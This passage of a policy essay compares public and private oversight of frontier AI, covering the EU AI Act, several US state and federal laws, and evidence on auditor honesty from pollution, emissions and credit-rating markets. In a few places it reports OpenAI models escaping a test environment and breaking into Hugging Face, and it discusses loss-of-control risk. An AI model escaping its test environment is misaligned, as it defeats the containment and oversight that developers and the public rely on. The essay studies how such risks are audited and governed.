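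The disagreement still matters for the AI Office, which would score well on the 2006 measure and poorly on the 2009 one. If Jackson and Roe are right, the AI Act's fines and recall powers will achieve little until the Office has more investigators. The UK institute is well staffed but has no legal powers, and neither study shows how well such an agency performs.

### Knowing where to look

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested more directly what inspectors achieve. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator and several hundred industrial plants. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for some plants and chose the extra visits at random. The others continued under the usual system, in which officials decided which plants to visit.

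Plants that received the extra inspections complied only slightly more than other plants. Duflo and colleagues proposed that this may be because the random visits went to the wrong plants, rather than because inspections don't work. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials had chosen themselves.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a statistical model of how the regulator picked its targets and how plants responded. Officials concentrated on the plants they suspected. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest might expect ten. In simulations, inspections of plants that officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This figure comes from the model, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct finding that extra random visits barely helped.

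The result supports giving public inspectors some discretion, which Landes and Posner thought private enforcers would lack. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI argued in Tech Policy Press that the AI Office, with only about 35 people on enforcement, should use its discretion to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Sending the same questionnaire to every provider above the computing threshold would be more like Gujarat's random visits.

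But a regulator needs good information to choose its inspections well, and even in Gujarat the regulator had a poor idea of which plants polluted most. The study found that better monitoring would have cut emissions further. The AI Office has far less experience with the companies it oversees than a pollution inspector has with local factories. The European Commission says the office has opened channels for complaints from the public and from businesses that build products on other companies' models. These complaints may help it decide which developers to inspect. Freedom to choose also lets a captured official avoid inspecting a developer, so the agency should have to record why it inspected one developer and not another.

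### Is government too slow, and can it hire?

Some parts of government have moved faster than others, and legislation has been slow. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission couldn't enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until two years later. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

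A law can fall behind the technology in that time. After the summer's break-ins, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. A private verifier could add escapes to its standard in a week, while the EU may need a court ruling or an amendment to do the same.

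Once officials had their powers, they moved much faster. The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after enforcement began, as Mätzler reports. The UK institute, which didn't have to wait for a law, has also kept up with new models. It tested GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model released in June 2026, alongside DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found that their cyber abilities matched those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. A regulator that knows the gap is shrinking can estimate how soon anyone with a computer will have access to a dangerous ability. Delegating technical detail to a body like this, and letting it revise its tests without new legislation, would answer much of the objection.

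Government can also hire experts if it changes how it pays them. An AISI job advertisement reposted by Jobijoba offered a £76,230 "technical talent allowance" on top of the ordinary civil-service salary of £68,770, for a total of £145,000. For technical roles, AISI can recruit people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, though security clearance for some roles usually requires at least two years' residence in the UK.

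These packages still can't match the wealth that a successful AI company can offer. Daniel Kokotajlo's OpenAI equity alone was worth nearly $2 million. But a regulator doesn't have to outbid developers for every specialist, because some will accept less money to work on public safety. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming the institute's chief technology officer and then, in September 2026, its vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

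The American centre has had more trouble with politics than with recruitment. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His replacement resigned a few months later. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, addressed reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. By November the centre had stopped, and former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

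Some supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. This risk weakens the argument from democratic accountability, because voters can't judge how well officials protect them if those officials keep the test results secret. A law could require the centre to publish its findings and give its director a fixed term, but protecting the centre from a president and Congress who agreed to cut its budget would be harder.

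## The case for dividing the work, and how current laws divide it

Under a mixed system, private auditors gather the evidence about frontier models, while the state sets developers' duties and punishes breaches. This division is meant to avoid two problems. If one government centre held all the evidence, a White House that disliked the findings would need to silence only that centre. A developer could ignore private auditors or hire different ones if they held the evidence and nobody else could act on it.

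Dividing the work takes far fewer officials than full public testing. If private auditors ran the most demanding tests on ten major models a year and an agency repeated them on two, the agency would need 3 to 33 full-time staff for those tests, a fifth of what Stein and colleagues' estimates imply for testing all ten. The American centre could pay that many people from its present funding of $10 million. It would also need staff to supervise the auditors and pursue breaches, but many of them could be generalists.

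Leaving punishment to public officials also preserves their discretion to overlook harmless breaches, which Landes and Posner valued. But officials can't punish a breach that an auditor finds but doesn't report, so this division of work depends on getting auditors' evidence to officials.

### What private auditors would do

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is a detailed plan for the private half of this arrangement. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The 48 listed authors include Ball, Weil and Trout, who each favour a rather different scheme, and staff of organisations that already test models, such as METR and Apollo Research. (Being listed doesn't mean that an author agrees with all of it.)

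Under this plan, an auditor checks whether a developer's safety claims are true and compares the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. To do this, the auditor may need to examine a model's internal workings, see how the company divides its computing power, read records of safety decisions and interview staff. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under strict terms, and the paper recommends similar terms for AI audits. For example, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises.

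The audit would cover the whole company, not just the products it sells. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, so an auditor examining only the public version of ChatGPT would have had no reason to look at the controls that failed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* ranks audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much confidence they justify. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company gives them. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do an audit at level 3 or 4.

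A developer might give its auditor a safer version of a model than the one its own engineers use, and a level 2 audit might not detect the difference. This is a significant limit on the mixed position. Officials who can demand documents and question staff under threat of a fine have a better chance of finding out, and so does an employee who can report it safely. The state therefore needs some power to gather evidence itself, even if it rarely uses that power.

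Even an honest auditor with full access may be unable to measure the right thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A government tester would have the same trouble, so this is a reason for caution about all testing and doesn't favour either side.

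Audit findings would also expire. Suppose an auditor finds that a model is safe to sell provided that a filter blocks questions about pathogens. If the developer later weakens the filter, the finding lapses automatically. New releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews. Software would monitor the parts that change daily, and auditors would return periodically to check what changes more slowly, such as how the company makes decisions.

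The plan is vaguest about what regulators would see. The auditor would give its full report to the company's board and executives and, "in some cases", to regulators, while the public would get a summary. If the full report showed that a developer had skipped three of its forty promised tests, the public might read only that testing was largely consistent with company policy. A regulator that received only the summary would have no grounds to act. For the division of labour to work, the law would have to require that the enforcing agency receive the full report every time, or at least whenever the auditor found a breach.

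*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit that inspects the firms that audit listed companies, supervise the auditors. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and the other authors hope that such a body could change its methods as quickly as a private company. They also want safeguards for auditors' independence, such as a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer.

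### Amodei's proposals

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a similar split but gives the state much more power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the essay at length. Amodei compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants AI regulation modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Models that fell short would have their release blocked or reversed.

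Anthropic had been less definite in 2024. It expected the law to eventually require some form of outside testing, but thought it was too early to say what standards a model should meet.

The policy framework that the company released alongside the June essay gives more detail about the private half. Within six months of enactment, each covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and publish a review. It could also publish its concerns, including any about how the developer behaved during the review, as long as it left out confidential details.

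In the review, the evaluator would also have to say whether the developer's redactions were appropriate, which is a sensible way to handle secret evidence. Suppose a developer's public report rates the risk of losing control of a model as low, but leaves out two pages of test results. An outsider can't tell whether those pages support the rating, but an evaluator who has read them could say publicly that they don't, without revealing their contents.

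The framework bars the evaluator from holding a financial interest in the developer, but the developer would still hire it and presumably pay its fee. The comparison with aviation is also inexact, because Amodei borrows the aviation agency's power to ground unsafe aircraft but would leave to private evaluators much of the inspection that public bodies do in aviation.

In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also proposed putting evaluators inside the companies and giving government the power to block risky training. Blocking training could stop a dangerous model earlier than blocking its release, which matters because a model can do harm during testing, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

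A weaker proposal from the same company had leaked in between. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act introduced in July. Hashim thought the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The November essay came after the leak and may be a better guide to what Anthropic supports today. Still, a company's draft bill shows which duties it would accept as binding law, so legislators have reason to read it more closely than the essays.

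### Trusting the developer and verifying

California's SB 53 instead has developers gather the evidence themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, explains why. Regulating AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. Companies hold much of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims.

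Under the law, a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report before it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 gives California few ways to check developers' claims. It doesn't require an outside audit or give the state a testing team. If a developer reports that its model can't help anyone make a pathogen, officials have no test results of their own to compare with the claim, and must hope that an incident or a whistleblower will reveal if it's false. The penalty is also small. In the earlier example, releasing a model a month sooner was worth €50 million, so a $1 million fine wouldn't change the decision even if the developer were certain to be caught,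 though bad publicity might be a stronger deterrent.

Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a starting point. They want California to build up its capacity for evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. A law that mainly gathers information is easy to revise, and *Trust but Verify* makes a reasonable case for starting with one. But by the report's own account, the risks have moved from hypothetical to documented in the year since SB 53 passed, which makes the missing checks more urgent.

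### What the enacted laws require

The laws below apply different mixtures of these ideas. The last two rows concern checks by private outsiders, not by officials.

| | EU AI Act and code | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the standard | The Act in outline, the code in more detail, each developer for its own risk tiers | Largely each developer, in its framework | Largely each developer, in its framework | IVOs propose methods; a state agency decides which IVOs qualify | Largely each developer, in its framework |
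| Collects the evidence | Developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office if it chooses | Developer and a yearly auditor | Developer | An auditor, if a developer hires one | Developer |
| Judges it | Developer, then the AI Office | Auditor, then the state | Developer, then the state | Auditor | Developer, then the state |
| Imposes a consequence | Commission: fines up to 3% of turnover or €15m, or withdrawal | The state | Attorney general sues for up to $1m per violation | No penalty for failing or refusing an audit | Attorney general sues for up to $1m, then $3m for repeat violations |
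| Who pays for the outside check | Developer | Developer | None required | Developer, if it wants one | None required |
| Is the outside check mandatory? | Normally, for developers that sign the code | Yes | No | No | No |

Illinois is the only American state in the table that requires frontier developers to have an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the audits must be annual and that the law also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing results. Each developer must also publish a safety framework, update it every year, and issue a report before deploying a new or modified frontier model.

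This is the closest any of these states comes to the mixed position. It also guarantees auditors the customers that a voluntary scheme lacks.

California has done roughly the reverse by creating a supply of approved auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition. The ban applies to auditors, not developers. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to determine by 1 January 2028 how it will designate the most expert auditors as IVOs.

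Before SB 813 was enacted, much of the standard-setting in the bill moved from a public body to private verifiers. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July would have created a seven-member commission to publish two standards for AI systems, one for minimum compliance with state law and a stricter one for advanced safety. The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, has no commission and doesn't require the state to write either standard. The agency must consider existing standards when it decides which applicants qualify as verifiers, but each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods.

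Under the final law, no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to build or sell AI in California. A developer that wants an assessment can pay for one at "reasonable market rates". The payment can't depend on the result, so an IVO may not, for example, charge $5 million for a pass and $1 million for a fail. The developer can still choose whether to hire the same IVO again the next year.

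The agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that consider factors such as conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity. But it may have little evidence on which to base these decisions. An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, its funding and changes to its governance, but the law doesn't require the report to include which systems it assessed or how those systems performed. The enacted law also omits the 2025 draft's duty to decertify models that fall short.

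An audit would also help a developer less in court than Fathom had hoped. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Unlike the Ohio bill, SB 813 would not require a family suing over a teenager's death to overturn a legal presumption first.

Such weak protection makes the audit hard to sell. In the earlier example, certification cost $20 million a year, and a developer had a 2% chance each year of losing a $500 million case. If evidence of an audit reduced that chance to 1.5%, the developer would save only $2.5 million a year in expected losses, so most of the demand would have to come from customers, insurers or other states. A developer that needs an audit for Illinois might well look for its auditor in California's registry, so the two states' laws could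 achieve more together than separately.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is closer to SB 53, which Singer and colleagues credit with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The act adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, so New York at least has officials whose job is to read what companies submit. It doesn't require an outside audit.

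Connecticut has chosen to pilot IVOs, and Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license them. The Transparency Coalition expects Virginia legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. Neither state has yet produced evidence about whether private verification makes AI safer.

The EU gives public officials more power than any other government in the table does, but it relies on developers and outside evaluators for much of the evidence. The duty to use outside evaluators comes from the voluntary code, so a developer that didn't sign the code could try to show compliance without them.

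The US government's current arrangement with developers is weaker than any of these laws. On 3 December 2026, the chairs of the White House's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines under a "nonbinding accord", as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes it, quoting Semafor. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The companies may well meet the deadlines, but the government can't impose a penalty under the accord if an auditor finds something alarming or a company dismisses the finding.

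### Three federal bills

Congress is considering stronger versions of the same division, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

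The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By November, the revised bill instead set a federal minimum, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Illinois could keep its yearly audits under the revised bill.

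The FRONTIER Act still relies on IVOs. In the July version, a licensed IVO would continuously assess each "very large" frontier developer, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The IVO would decide whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and precautions reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, puts the number of such developers at roughly five. Developers in the next tier down would need only an annual audit.

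Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute, where Congress would struggle to keep them up to date. An IVO could change its tests as models changed. The sponsors went further when they introduced the June draft. In a Q&A from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, they called private verifiers "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator. The UK's AI Security Institute is a fairly good counterexample, since it has kept testing new models as they appear.

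The flexibility also has a drawback, because under the July bill a private company would decide how much risk is acceptable. Officials could limit that discretion through regulations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists what the bill leaves to an under secretary at the Commerce Department, including minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and IVOs' assessments, conflict-of-interest rules, and the circumstances in which an IVO loses its licence. If the implementing office is too small to write good rules, the IVOs will decide much of this themselves.

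The July bill set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that gained $50 million by releasing a model a month early, and committed one violation for those 30 days, would owe at most $30 million. The breach would be profitable even if the developer were certain to be caught, so the power to block models would matter more than the fine.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would use that power routinely. A developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, but IVOs would again do the testing. In September, Schiff (2026) had called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

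The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators would test models before developers used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three. Its main drawback is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

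SAFE's supporters can argue that the government doesn't need private auditors. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), commenting on a plan for private assessors, points out that somebody would have to build that industry from scratch. With only about five frontier developers, government assessment might be both faster and more independent. At $250,000 each, ten evaluators at each of five companies would cost about $12.5 million a year. This is more than the American centre's whole budget, but less than Anthropic's revenue every two hours, on average, in the third quarter of 2026.

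The centre's recent history shows that money isn't the only obstacle. The Institute for Security and Technology also warns that any requirement to test models before release will be only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up with them. A SAFE evaluator whose superiors wanted good news could be as constrained as an auditor who wanted another contract. Anthropic's framework would let IVOs publish their findings, so the public might learn about a dangerous model that an administration preferred not to discuss.

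### Who has the final word

Under the enacted laws, the developer decides whether to release a model, and no private auditor has the final word. In the EU, the Commission can reverse that decision afterwards. The frontier laws in California, Illinois and New York let the state punish certain breaches but don't make the developer wait for approval.

Public officials have the final word on penalties, but under the state laws developers write much of the standard they can be punished for breaking, so officials have less control than they seem to. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that answers more than 20% of a set of bioweapons questions, and another promises only to take "appropriate measures". Both release models that answer 30%. The attorney general would have a good case against the first developer and a much weaker one against the second, even though the models are equally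 dangerous. A developer that expects strict enforcement therefore has a reason to promise less.

To correct this, an outside auditor has to be able to find that a developer's framework is too weak, not just check whether the developer followed it. Someone also has to be able to make the developer change it. The EU's AI Office can dispute a developer's view of what risk is acceptable, and this difference from the American state laws matters more than the size of its fines.

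California may be next to claim such a power. In November, a report that Newsom commissioned recommended that the state be able to issue emergency shutdown orders and limit how far AI automates its own development. It also recommended placing independent monitors in AI companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised that from January he will work with the legislature on the recommendations.

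All three federal bills would go further than current state laws by giving the Commerce Department the final decision on a dangerous model. Only SAFE would have the department's own evaluators test the model first. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could overrule the developer, but they would rely largely on the judgement of an organisation hired by the developer.

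## Does an auditor paid by the company report honestly?

An auditor paid by the developer can still have good reasons to report honestly. Suppose an auditor with a $5 million contract discovers that its client skipped an important safety test. An honest report carries a 60% chance of losing the contract, so honesty costs the auditor $3 million on average. If it lies and is exposed, it loses a licence worth $40 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, lying costs $2 million on average, which is less than honesty costs. With a 10% chance, lying costs $4 million, so the auditor does better to report honestly.

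More generally, an auditor that cares only about money will report honestly when

e × L > q × V

where e is the chance that someone exposes a false report, L is what the auditor would then lose, q is the chance that an honest report loses the client, and V is what the client is worth. With the figures above, honesty pays once the chance of exposure passes 7.5%. But a good client is worth more than one year's fee. If the auditor expects five years of work, V is $25 million and the chance of exposure has to pass 37.5%.

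Auditors also have consciences and professional standards, so we can't use the formula to work out how often they lie. The best evidence on that comes from other industries.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends its report to both the factory and the state regulator.

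The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports. But plants and auditors both said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average plant paid about $480, while taking the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

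In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement alongside the extra-inspections experiment described earlier. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to the reform, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old system.

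Each plant in the reform group had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made back-checks, which are unannounced second inspections to test whether the first inspector reported truthfully. They repeated a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never competed for these plants' audits.

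In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The more accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also made back-checks at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors often reported readings just under the limit: 73% of their figures fell between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

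The reform made such false reports about 80% less likely. It didn't end them, since auditors in the reform group still reported 39% of particle readings just under the limit, when the back-checks found only 14% there. Hiring better auditors can't fully explain the improvement, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully where the reform applied.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. The reform group polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

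The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. Truthful reports probably changed these plants' behaviour because the regulator was most likely to punish them severely. It threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10% of the time when it found a plant slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

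### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers tested the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution in the reform group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, while the comparison group's reports stayed roughly flat. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise it, and something else may have changed at the same time.

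Back-checks may also improve accuracy on their own. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old system became more accurate at other plants under that system. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The researchers think the parts of the reform depend on each other. If nobody checks an assigned auditor, it can collect the higher fee without auditing properly, or take a secret payment from the plant. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings an auditor business, even with some back-checks. Both arguments are plausible, but they rest on economic reasoning that the experiment didn't test.

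Some features of the experiment would also be hard to reproduce in AI. The central pool held money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test how well a pool would work if the polluters had to fund it. The researchers assigned the auditors themselves. In a real scheme, an official or a board would have to do this, and companies could lobby either one. The reform lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that over a longer period the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors.

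Still, this was a randomised test with real companies and a working regulator, and it found a large effect on what auditors reported. The researchers estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

### Competition among car testers

New York State requires emissions tests for cars, and private garages do most of the testing. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can compete for customers by passing cars that should fail, but not by charging less. Passing these cars helps a garage keep their owners' repair business.

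*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million car tests at more than 11,000 testing stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra competitor led stations to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The effect was slightly larger after adjusting for mileage, model and neighbourhood.

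Several details suggest that competition caused the leniency, although this wasn't an experiment and busy areas differ from quiet ones in many ways. Stations that tested only their own organisation's fleet, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. New stations, which were struggling to win customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones. When a station failed a car, the owner was 11% less likely to return the next year.

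The effect of competition also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but doing so resets several indicators that the test also checks. Cars built before 2001 could pass with two of these indicators unset, while newer cars could have only one. Competition made stations more lenient with the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

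In 2010 New York State carried out nearly 7,000 audits of testing stations, some of them undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Cheating was evidently still worthwhile despite this supervision.

A fixed fee therefore does little to keep a tester honest if the customer can switch to another tester next year. California's SB 813 has the same weakness, because it bars fees that depend on the result but lets the developer choose its verifier. AI testers also have far more room for judgement than a mechanic with a computerised test. The European think tank interface notes that people who test general-purpose models have great discretion over their methods, which gives them ways to bias the result. For example, a tester who wanted a model to pass could stop looking for problems early.

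More competition doesn't always lead to more cheating. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) presents a model in which a market with many small firms can resist misconduct, for instance if the firms respond to a new rival by specialising. AI verifiers might specialise in this way if one tested only biological risks and another only security. A developer that needed a biological test would then have no other verifier to choose, though the specialist would still want to be hired again the next year.

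### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling complicated securities shopped for an agency that would approve their securities, which pressured the agencies to be lenient. Gabriel Weil, who wants insurers to do the checking, uses this history as a warning about independent verification organizations (IVOs).

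Some of the research Duflo and colleagues cite suggests that ignorance was only part of the problem, because at least some people at one rating agency knew better than its published ratings. In 2011 John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two of the agency's teams, both of which judged bundles of debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that produced the ratings, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades.

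Another 2011 study, by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, compared the ratings that the same companies received from an agency paid by borrowers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake.

The rating industry was also highly concentrated, as the market for AI auditors is likely to be. In theory, concentration should make ratings more honest, because an agency with a valuable reputation has more to lose from a scandal. Research by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, which Bennett and colleagues discuss, found that bond ratings rose and became less accurate when a third agency entered the market. Having fewer agencies may therefore have been better, but it evidently wasn't enough to keep ratings reliable. Even with only three auditors to choose from, an AI developer could still look for a lenient one.

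In the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, auditors had a second source of income from their clients. Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and it ignored signs of fraud when they appeared, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). If the auditor in the opening illustration also earned $10 million in consulting fees from its client, it would risk $15 million by reporting honestly. With a 60% chance of losing it all, the expected cost of honesty would be $9 million, so the auditor would be better off reporting honestly only if the chance of a dishonest report being exposed were above 22.5%.

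Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put US company auditors under a private non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Auditors had no such overseer before. The act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their clients. In the formula, the overseer raises both the chance of exposure and the auditor's loss from it, while the restrictions make each client less valuable to the auditor.

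But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. It is hard to tell how much the overseer made audits more honest after 2002, because Congress made other changes at the same time and the scandals must have frightened auditors. The overseer's record is therefore weaker evidence that a remedy works than the Gujarat experiment, even though *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar overseer for AI.

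Some psychologists doubt that incentives can fix the problem. Max Bazerman and colleagues argued that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, even if they mean to. The Gujarat results are fairly encouraging, since auditors there became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, and a team that works inside an AI company for months might grow much closer to its client.

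### Should the government pay for catches?

A government could give verifiers a reason to be thorough by paying them itself. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use a mathematical model of Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market to argue that paying verifiers a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch would fail.

The model has a government, a group of private regulators and a group of AI companies. The government first decides how to pay the regulators. Each regulator then chooses to be either thorough, which costs more, or superficial. The companies see which kind of regulator they have and decide whether to develop AI safely. Unsafe companies save money and move faster, so they are more likely to win the race to a valuable new product, but they risk a disaster. A thorough regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company and slowing it down, while a superficial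 one has no chance.

Companies can see what kind of regulator they have, so they can behave safely under a thorough one and unsafely under a superficial one. This makes the bounty ineffective, because once a regulator pays for good tools, its clients become safe and it has no violations to catch and earns nothing. It then returns to superficial checks, and its clients become unsafe again. Polinsky's enforcers had much the same problem, since they lost their income when they deterred violations.

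Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator, then takes the money back if it finds that a regulator missed an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's profit under each scheme, using the model's main values and treating one unit as $1 million. Being thorough costs an extra $1 million, and the government's payment is $1.2 million.

| How the companies behave | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, superficial regulator | Vigilant, thorough regulator | Vigilant, superficial regulator |
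|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −$1m | $0 | $0.2m | $0 |
| Always unsafe | −$0.28m | $0 | −$0.57m | $0 |
| Always safe | −$1m | $0 | $0.2m | $1.2m |

When companies adjust their behaviour to the regulator, a thorough regulator loses $1 million under the bounty and makes $200,000 under vigilant incentives. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough.

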